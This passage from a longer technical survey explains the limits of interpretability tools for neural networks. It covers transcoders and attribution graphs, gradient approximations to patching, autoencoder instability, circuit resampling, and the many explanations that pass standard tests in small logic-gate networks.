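For example, a layer with two neurons might store three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (1, 0) mean only the first feature is present, and (−1, 0) means the second and third are both present. But an autoencoder with a spare unit could add a fourth direction, (−1, 0), and explain the second case with one active feature instead of two. Training may favour this if the second and third features often occur together. The activations alone don't show whether (−1, 0) represents one feature or two in the network.

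### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes a state but not how the network computed it, so Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, the substitute layers described in the previous section, for circuit analysis. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Circuit Tracing* with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic.

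Putting these features in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For each prompt, the researchers then make two corrections. They add whatever the features failed to reproduce as fixed "error nodes", and they hold the attention patterns at the values from the original run. With both in place, the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution of an earlier feature is

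activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

A graph is a hypothesis, and evidence for it has to come from interventions on the original model. The exact match with the original output is not evidence for the graph, because the error nodes guarantee that match.

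### Patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching can measure how much one component matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) defines a component's score as the change in the model's output on a clean input when the component's value is replaced with the one it has on a corrupted input. Computing exact scores for every connection takes two runs per connection per example, which is too slow for large models.

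A cheaper method estimates the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ change in activation × gradient

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components, so the computation needed no longer grows with their number. The results are less accurate than those from patching, because a gradient measures the effect of small changes and patching makes large ones. In the XOR network, for example, we can patch only z = x + y − 1, the input to h2 before the ReLU.

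| Clean input | Corrupted input | Change in z | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −2 | −2 | +4 | +2 |

In the first row, h2 is off, so a small change does nothing and the estimate misses the effect. In the second, the estimate is twice the true effect. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs gives −1, which makes both estimates correct, but only because the ReLU here switches on exactly halfway between the two values. Edge attribution patching, a popular method, uses the single gradient, while its "integrated gradients" variants average gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted values.

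### Storage and the number of experiments

Suppose a model has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next. Storing these numbers at 2 bytes each takes 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes, or about 262 kilobytes, per token. A billion tokens take about 262 terabytes, not counting the neurons inside each layer or the attention patterns.

Researchers rarely keep all of a network's activations. They study a few layers, or they discard activations after use and run the model again when they need more. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens but held only 10 million in a buffer. Researchers therefore mostly save storage by using more computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each autoencoder, which covered a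 single layer.

The number of possible experiments is a harder limit. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits. At a thousand runs a second, testing every pair on one input would take about eight minutes and every group of three about two days, but no computer could test every subset. Testing only single components can miss some that matter. If two components carry the same information and the output needs only one of them, ablating either alone has no effect, and only ablating both reveals their role. A later section covers complexity theory, which addresses whether a cleverer search can avoid trying the subsets.

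Using autoencoder features as components makes the problem worse. With 32,768 features at each of two layers, there are about a billion possible connections between them.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitLasso, which finds circuits without interventions. It records activations over many inputs, then predicts each component's activations from those of components computed earlier in the network. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones give the circuit's connections. They tested it on 16 small transformers with known circuits and on one standard language task, with these average results.

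| Method | Wrong connections per circuit | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 |

Four-fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were connections it missed. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, it selected features in 107 seconds, while a method based on patching took 908.

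The saving comes with the limitation described in the first section, that recordings show only which values vary together. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, probably due to sentences that happen to contain both. They warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects, so the method seems most useful for narrowing down which interventions to try.

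### Whether autoencoders find the right directions

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and formed each data point by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 units and with the number of active units matched to the number of directions in each data point.

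When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. One kind closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were far more common than others, as researchers think happens in real models, each of the four kinds explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

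An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations quite well using the wrong parts. This result is more worrying because the data fitted the method's assumption exactly.

For real models, researchers rely on indirect measures, such as how easily a language model can describe a feature. To test these measures, Korznikov and colleagues deliberately handicapped some autoencoders. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the patterns that determine when each feature is active. In a third, they let the directions move only within a limited angle of their random starting points. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the handicapped versions did nearly as well as normal ones.

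| Measure | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction at that limit still has a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere. That may be enough to learn something real. This can't explain the good scores of the versions with fully fixed parts, however, so good scores still don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

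Heap and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by randomising the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were those where the feature was active. Scores on this task overlapped for trained and random weights in the largest model, but in the smallest the random copies scored clearly lower. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, and scores fell almost to chance.

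The control suggests an explanation. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its internal states still depend on which word it received. A feature that is active only on "cat" is easy to describe and predict, and an autoencoder can find it in either the trained or the random network. The description is accurate, but it doesn't show what the network learned in training.

Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and this measure did distinguish the two kinds of network. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random copies. Random networks are therefore a useful baseline, and a claim about a learned mechanism needs evidence that they would not also produce.

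### How many features recur with a new random seed

Autoencoders, like parameter decompositions, can give different results with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this by pairing the features of two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by what it reads or by what it writes, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. For one with 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even across nine seeds of the Pythia autoencoder, about 35% of features appeared in only one run.

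Longer training increased the overlap, while more features or more active features reduced it. Older autoencoders with a simple sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of small ones on GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement. TopK autoencoders had low agreement even though they were by far the best at recovering known directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

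Features that appeared in only one run were harder to describe on average, but some had excellent descriptions, so any single run probably misses features that people would find meaningful.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in hardly any. The 75% figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, no doubt partly because these autoencoders were smaller and features were matched only by what they write.

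The unstable features mattered little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of stable features and, because unstable features were active less often, sets of unstable ones four times as large. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The unstable features also tended to be more superficial. For example, 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

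Taken together, though, the unstable features occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. This region had fewer dimensions than that of the stable features. For example, with two neurons, one run might find directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature recurs by the 0.7 rule, but both sets span the same plane. In such cases, the plane is the reproducible finding, and it may be a mistake to ask which set of directions is the true one.

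Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most. After brief retraining, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But a stable method can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time. The random-weight tests also show that an easily described feature can recur for reasons unrelated to learning.

### What the replacement leaves out

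Ameisen and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of their transcoders. The largest one for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active. When they replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLP layers with its transcoder, without error nodes, the most likely next word matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding because the researchers chose ones where the model predicted the right word, but not with very high confidence.

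In an attribution graph, the missing part appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. On ordinary prompts, enough remains to trace some of the steps. Haiku refused a test prompt, written in a jumble of capital and small letters, that asked it to write malware. Nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

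Even a replacement with low error can reach the same activations by another route. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder condenses this chain into a few features in the first layer. Its graphs are shorter and easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs may misrepresent the mechanism. The sparsity penalty probably contributes to this condensing, because one feature that writes to ten layers incurs a smaller penalty than ten features that each write to one.

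To check for this, they made the same change in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking influences, and the influence they assigned to pairs of features had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. They are therefore a reasonable guide to which features affect each other, but they poorly predict the exact result of an intervention many layers away.

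### Circuits that change with the sample and the ablation value

Méloux and colleagues examined how much circuits depend on the examples and settings used to find them. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks: choosing the right name in a short story, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a date range with a later year.

Exact patching scores were feasible to compute in GPT-2 small. A connection's exact score typically varied across inputs by about half its average. Its score under edge attribution patching, which is an approximation, often varied by more than its average. The variation in exact scores occurs because the model relies on different connections for different inputs. Most of the additional variation comes from the approximation.

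Researchers find a circuit by averaging each connection's scores over a dataset and keeping the connections with the highest averages. Small changes in the averages can add or remove many connections. Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
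|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New examples from the same source | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of 20 connections each with an overlap of 0.56 share about 14 connections. Resampling changes circuits more than new examples do, probably because it draws examples with replacement, so each resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original examples, some of them several times. The errors in the last row are not strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement.

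The value that replaces a component's activation also matters. In the XOR network, fixing h2 at 0 gave a different result from fixing it at its average. Méloux and colleagues found a similar effect in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, on the task with dates. Replacing activations with their averages gave a circuit of 28 connections. Replacing them with values from corrupted inputs gave one of 16, and the reported overlap of 0.571 implies that all 16 are among the 28, so these two results are compatible. But when they also combined the scores using the median instead of the sum, they got a circuit of 10 connections, and the overlap implies that only 3 of these are among the 28.

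All three circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs. Circuit error was therefore no basis for preferring one of them, even though two had almost nothing in common.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They caution that instability doesn't prove several explanations are equally good, because some of it comes from small samples and rough approximations and could be reduced with more computing. Their tests covered only edge attribution patching and its relatives, so other methods may be more stable.

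### How far anyone has read production models

Every method in this section requires access to the network's internal states. When a commercial model's weights are private, only its developer can apply these methods to it, and outsiders can check the findings only on other models. The tests of seeds, random weights and resampling described above all used open models.

The most detailed public study of a commercial model's internals is still Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used attribution graphs to study a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. They report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, judging by their own impression rather than a fixed test. They add that the published examples are successes, and that even in these they found only a small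 fraction of the mechanisms at work.

In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the longer path in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose the strength of the change. Some other swaps, such as those with places that aren't US states, needed a stronger change.

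When the model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" are active before the line begins, and changing them changes the line's last word. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

One cause of the failures is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise omits how the model identified the right option. Another cause is that the graphs include only active features, while some answers depend on a feature being inactive. For example, when Haiku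 recognises a famous name, it suppresses features for "can't answer".

Researchers can also introduce errors when they label features. Ameisen and colleagues tested features for addition on every pair of numbers in the range they studied, and found that they had mislabelled several. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it was in fact active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Similar mistakes would be harder to detect in features about refusals or harmful requests, because nobody can test every case.

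According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend the method. The 2026 studies described above reveal more about the instruments than about commercial models, but they also show a practical use. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, profession was correlated with gender. On balanced data, the classifier was right 71% of the time overall and 23% of the time for the worst-affected group. After the researchers removed features related to gender and retrained the classifier, these figures rose to 97% and 92%.

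That is a real improvement, but it is not evidence that the researchers traced a mechanism, because the features came from a single layer and the researchers picked the gender-related ones by hand. A simple probe on the same kind of features reached 95% and 91%.

### The microprocessor test

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether complete recordings are what these methods lack, using a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor at every moment. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as examples of behaviour.

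First they disabled the transistors one at a time. A little under half made no difference, and nearly as many stopped all three games from running. A small group stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to circuits for general operations such as addition, and none is specific to Donkey Kong, although the results could suggest otherwise.

They then found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although these transistors have no direct role in setting brightness. A statistical summary of all the recordings picked out a few real signals, including the chip's clock. None of the analyses explained the chip as an engineer would, with registers that hold numbers, an adder that combines them and a decoder that interprets the instructions.

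Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is a poor model of a brain, and it is a poor model of a trained network too. People designed the 6502 with few spare parts, whereas networks often keep working after losing a component. But this difference affects only how the two respond to damage, so it doesn't explain why complete recordings of the chip failed to reveal the adder.

A better reply is that the experiments were crude, because the three games exercise thousands of operations at once. Someone who could write programs for the chip could run two additions that differ in a single digit and see which transistors change. Researchers who study neural networks have that freedom, and the best work on modular addition made full use of it. However, a researcher would think of such an experiment only if they already suspected that the chip contains an adder.

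Enthusiasts reverse-engineered the 6502 by photographing the chip's surface and reconstructing its wiring, which made the simulation possible. They knew what a transistor looks like, and anyone trained in digital logic can recognise gates and registers in the wiring. Nanda and colleagues had a similar advantage when they recognised trigonometric identities in their network. For most of what a language model does, no one has a list of likely parts to look for.

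## Counting the explanations that pass the tests

A computer can list nearly every possible explanation of a network of about ten neurons, though nobody can do this for a language model. Méloux and colleagues did this for small networks to find out how many explanations pass the field's standard tests. They took the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if only one value is consistent with the data. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, their sum is identifiable but neither number is. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests.

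### How many candidates there are

A Boolean function of n inputs gives 0 or 1 for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of input values, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. There are 16 functions of two inputs and 65,536 of four, and the number of functions of ten inputs has 309 digits.

Testing a network on every possible input identifies its overall function but doesn't show what its hidden neurons compute. With two binary inputs and six hidden neurons, each neuron could represent any of 16 functions, which gives 16⁶ combinations, or about 17 million. Each function also has infinitely many formulas unless a researcher limits their length, because one can always add a redundant step. The 56 formulas for XOR in the first section are only those with at most three levels.

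The number of possible locations grows quickly too. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output (2-3-3-1) has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. Each connection can be inside or outside a circuit, so there are 2¹⁸ subsets.

| Network | Connections | Subsets of connections |
|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2-3-3-1 | 18 | 262,144 |
| 2-4-4-1 | 28 | about 268 million |
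| 2-5-5-1 | 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |

Some of these subsets don't connect the inputs to the output, so the number of possible circuits is somewhat lower.

### An exhaustive search

The main example was a 2-3-3-1 network that Méloux and colleagues trained to compute XOR. They asked two questions about each of the two orders in which researchers look for explanations:

- Where-then-what: does only one circuit reproduce the network's behaviour?
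- Where-then-what: given a circuit, is there only one way to interpret its neurons?
- What-then-where: does only one algorithm match the network under interventions?
- What-then-where: given an algorithm, is there only one place in the network where it fits?

They looked for circuits by running each part of the network on its own, and called a circuit perfect if it computed XOR without error. They then interpreted each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 on (0, 0), 0.6 when exactly one input is 1, and 1.2 on (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if the boundary between "false" and "true" is 0.3, and AND if it is 0.9. The search keeps both possibilities and continues to the next layer, where each may branch again.

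In the other order, the researchers started with a candidate algorithm. They assigned its variables to every possible group of neurons and measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of each mapping. They kept the mappings with a perfect score and did not count nested mappings separately. In this example they tried only two algorithms.

| What they counted in the XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
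| Perfect circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations per perfect circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all perfect circuits | 45,543 |
| Perfect minimal mappings for the two algorithms | 159 |

The answer to all four questions was therefore no. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, and so did many locations.

The circuit test rejects all but about one in 3,000 subsets of the trained network's connections. Many subsets still pass because the network has more connections than it needs. The handmade XOR network from the first section has no spare connections. Of the 64 subsets of its six connections, only the full set computes XOR, so it has exactly one perfect circuit. Several algorithms still scored perfectly on it, so finding a unique circuit doesn't always identify a unique algorithm.

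### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with hidden layers two to five neurons wide. As width increased, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, even though a wide network could leave most of its neurons idle. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation.

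Training one network on several tasks did reduce the number of explanations, but it did not eliminate the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues kept the width at three and trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates, using the same hidden neurons for every gate. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, after which the change was no longer statistically significant. They had expected a decrease because a network with more to do has less room for duplicates.

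Training networks to a loss of 10⁻⁵ or lower made little difference. These networks matched slightly fewer algorithms, but each algorithm had as many mappings as before. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so even a perfect score doesn't show that training put the algorithm there. Tests on random networks found the same problem with sparse autoencoders.

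For a more realistic task, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It takes 784 pixels as input, and its later layers have 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. They could not search the whole network, so they separated the final 3-3-3-1 part, fed it the activations that real images produce, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. If the first part contains any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because each of those found in the final part can complete it.

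### What the counts miss and what they repeat

Several of these numbers are lower bounds. In the experiments on width, the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components, because there were too many others. It also assigned each gate to a single neuron when interpreting a circuit, although a real network can spread a variable over several.

On the other hand, some of the counted explanations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues publish the details for one network with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, including all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In eight of those 24, the two neurons just before the output, p and q, always have opposite values. p is 1 when the inputs are equal, and q is 1 when they differ. The eight form two groups of four, which label the first layer differently. Within each group, the interpretations disagree only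 about the output gate:

- NOT p
- q
- q AND NOT p
- p implies q

These gates give different answers only when p and q are equal, which never happens on any input. The 24 interpretations use only six ways of labelling the neurons' activations, with four versions of each. The six labellings differ in substance, since three treat a certain first-layer neuron as a test for AND (or its negation) and the other three treat it as a test for OR.

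An intervention that forces p and q to be equal could distinguish the four gates in the list. The circuit-first search checks only that the labels are consistent on ordinary runs and never makes this intervention, which is probably one reason its counts are so much larger.

The interventional search gave a much simpler result on the same network. Of the 56 formulas for XOR, 52 failed, and the other four had twelve perfect minimal mappings between them. Two of these four formulas are the other two with some variables negated, and their variables map to the same neurons, so the twelve mappings reduce to six. (Méloux and colleagues say they excluded trivial variations such as negated gates from their main experiments, so the counts from those experiments may not include such pairs.) One of the two remaining formulas is "OR and not AND", and the other adds a redundant second check that OR is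 true.

Under this test, all the surviving explanations describe nearly the same algorithm. They all place AND in the same neuron, but differ in which of two other neurons carries OR, or whether both do. This network seems fairly typical of its size, since networks of width three matched 2.7 algorithms on average, with about ten mappings in total. The published lists don't show whether the much larger counts for wider networks would shrink as much if similar explanations were grouped, but 910,000 interpretations are not all different ideas about how a network works.

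### When two explanations are the same

Removing duplicates by hand requires a rule for what counts as a duplicate. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this rule, a network with two interchangeable copies of a part has two incompatible explanations, although an engineer would call one copy a backup.

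Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose another rule. They call a network an implementation of an explanation if the explanation fits it. Two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

Under the rule, two explanations that both passed in the first section are different. The handmade XOR network fits both "OR and not AND" and the counting explanation. In another possible network, h1 is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, h2 is 1 only on (1, 1), and the output is h1 − h2. This network fits "OR and not AND", but if each variable must have neurons of its own, it doesn't fit the counting explanation, because neither unit holds the count.

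The number of explanations that pass the tests depends on which mappings the researcher allows and how much detail the explanations contain. An explanation that copies out the network's weights fits only that network, while one that gives only the network's outputs fits every network with those outputs. As a later section explains, a detailed algorithm can be as uninformative as a list of outputs if the researcher allows any mapping.

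Since nobody can list all the implementations of an explanation, Sun and Toneva sample them. Their method, Congruity, compares two models without interpreting either:

1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation the same.
2. Check whether two variants of model 1 have activations at least as similar to each other as one of them has to a variant of model 2. Similarity here means how well a linear formula predicts one model's activations from the other's.
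3. Do the same starting from model 2.
4. Repeat this for n rounds, and let s be the number of times that variants of the same model were at least as similar.

The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons won by variants of the same model. If the models share an explanation, variants of the same model should win about half of the comparisons, which gives a score of about 1. If they don't, variants of the same model should win almost always, which gives a score near 0. In 100 rounds, 110 wins would give a score of 0.9 and 190 wins would give 0.1.

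Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task where they knew the answer: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored lower, and the group of all four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43. Pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01. The score can therefore detect degrees of similarity that a yes-or-no rule would miss.

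Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name in a short story. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few mixed pairs scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not explain. If the method is reliable, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to understand this behaviour in the one with 2.8 billion.

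Sun and Toneva also prove that if two models' activations differ by more than certain error terms allow, their explanations must differ, but that the reverse holds only for fairly detailed explanations. When an explanation is very abstract, its implementations vary so much that similar activations guarantee little.

Congruity compares two networks and can't be used to choose between two explanations of the same one, so it does not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. Measuring it also requires knowing which components lie outside a model's circuit, and the circuits that researchers find in language models can change a great deal depending on the sample.

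### Whether tiny networks are a fair test

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from large language models, and that the problem might be milder in those models. But they argue that anyone who believes this has to show why the problem would disappear.

There are two plausible reasons why fewer explanations might pass the tests in a language model than in a small network. A network with two binary inputs has only four possible inputs, so a neuron's activations have to fit a gate in only four cases. A language model receives billions of different inputs, and each is another chance for a wrong explanation to fail. A language model also uses the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, and the experiments with several gates suggest that this reduces ambiguity.

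The digit classifier weakens the first argument, because 3,209 circuits in a part of the network with only ten units still passed the tests on thousands of different images. But that experiment counted only circuits, and separating zeros from ones is so easy that the network probably needed little of its capacity.

The previous section gave more direct evidence from a language model. Circuit error could not distinguish between very different circuits in a Llama model with a billion parameters, the same problem as in the XOR network. This result doesn't show how many equally good explanations the model has.

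### Stricter tests

One response is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA, which is derived from the theory of causal abstraction, omits some of the theory's requirements. Under the full theory, an explanation must account for all of the network's states, and there must be a causal reason for leaving out any component. The form of IIA they used also changes only one variable at a time, and a stricter version could change several at once. They did not test how many of their explanations would meet these stricter requirements.

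A stricter test can show that two competing explanations are both incomplete, as happened in the dispute over networks that multiply permutations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this dispute as its opening example of two apparently valid explanations that contradict each other. Wu and colleagues' work on compact proofs later showed that neither had explained how the neurons work together. The earlier tests were too weak to reveal these gaps.

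A test can also be so strict that nothing passes. Gao (2025) writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and try to work up to the stronger ones. The same difficulty arises in adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), since nobody knows how much robustness to harmful ablations to demand.

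Even a perfectly chosen test might leave more than one explanation. If a network contains two copies of the same part and either copy is enough on its own, a correct test should accept both locations.

### Choosing the simplest

When several explanations pass, scientists often prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They question whether one extra node should rule out a completely different explanation, and they report that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

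It is also unclear what to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three kinds of simplicity that can rank explanations differently:

- Parsimony counts the things that an explanation mentions.
- Conciseness is the length of the explanation in bits.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

For example, a table of the first million square numbers is very long, but a short program can produce it, so it is simple by the last measure and not by the second. Parsimony counts a complicated thing and a simple thing as one each, an obvious weakness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention. In the handmade XOR network, the explanation with the fewest variables treats the entire hidden layer as one variable and gives almost no information about it.

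Which formula counts as simpler also depends on which gates we treat as basic. With AND, OR and NOT, "(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)" uses four gates and "(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)" uses five. If we also allow "a and not b" as a basic gate, as Méloux and colleagues do when they interpret circuits, both use three.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest preferring explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They define this with the quantity

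log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases this quantity. The explanations in the XOR experiments all fit the data perfectly, so the first term is 0 and only complexity matters. The rule then removes the formula that checks OR twice, because deleting the second check makes it shorter and no less accurate. But it can't decide which of two neurons carries OR, since moving the variable from one to the other changes neither term.

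Bushnaq and colleagues ask which description of a language model researchers should try to shorten. Sparse autoencoders are trained to give short descriptions of a network's activations, while VPD is designed to give short descriptions of the weights the network needs on each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, and the other two can be poor substitutes. For instance, a single bit can record whether a number is prime, but computing that bit may take many steps. Bushnaq and colleagues chose their penalties as a stand-in for computational simplicity, but say they have no reason to think the choice is the best one. They consider it an open problem to measure, in general, how simple a part's computation is.

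They also suggest that a future version of the method could make some of the choices unnecessary by ranking the parts according to how much each affects the output. One decomposition could then yield either a short, rough description or a long, accurate one. Explanations that differ only in this way would be compatible, since the shorter one would just leave out more.

### Explanations that only need to work

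Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the expectation of a single explanation instead of changing the tests. Perhaps an explanation that lets people predict and control a network doesn't have to be the only one. Classical mechanics is a good precedent, because its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists choose whichever is more convenient.

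The comparison with physics is strongest when the rival explanations agree on everything that matters to the user. In physics, mathematicians can derive one version from the other, so the two also agree in cases that nobody has tested. Rival explanations of a network have only been shown to agree on the tests they passed. The Boolean and counting explanations of the XOR network agree on every binary input, but when a single activation is swapped, one predicts 0 and the other −1. So anyone who uses an explanation to predict the effect of a new intervention has a practical reason to care which one is right.

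In late 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up the pursuit of complete explanations and turning to more practical work. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also led the 2023 reverse engineering of the modular addition network. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests where success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

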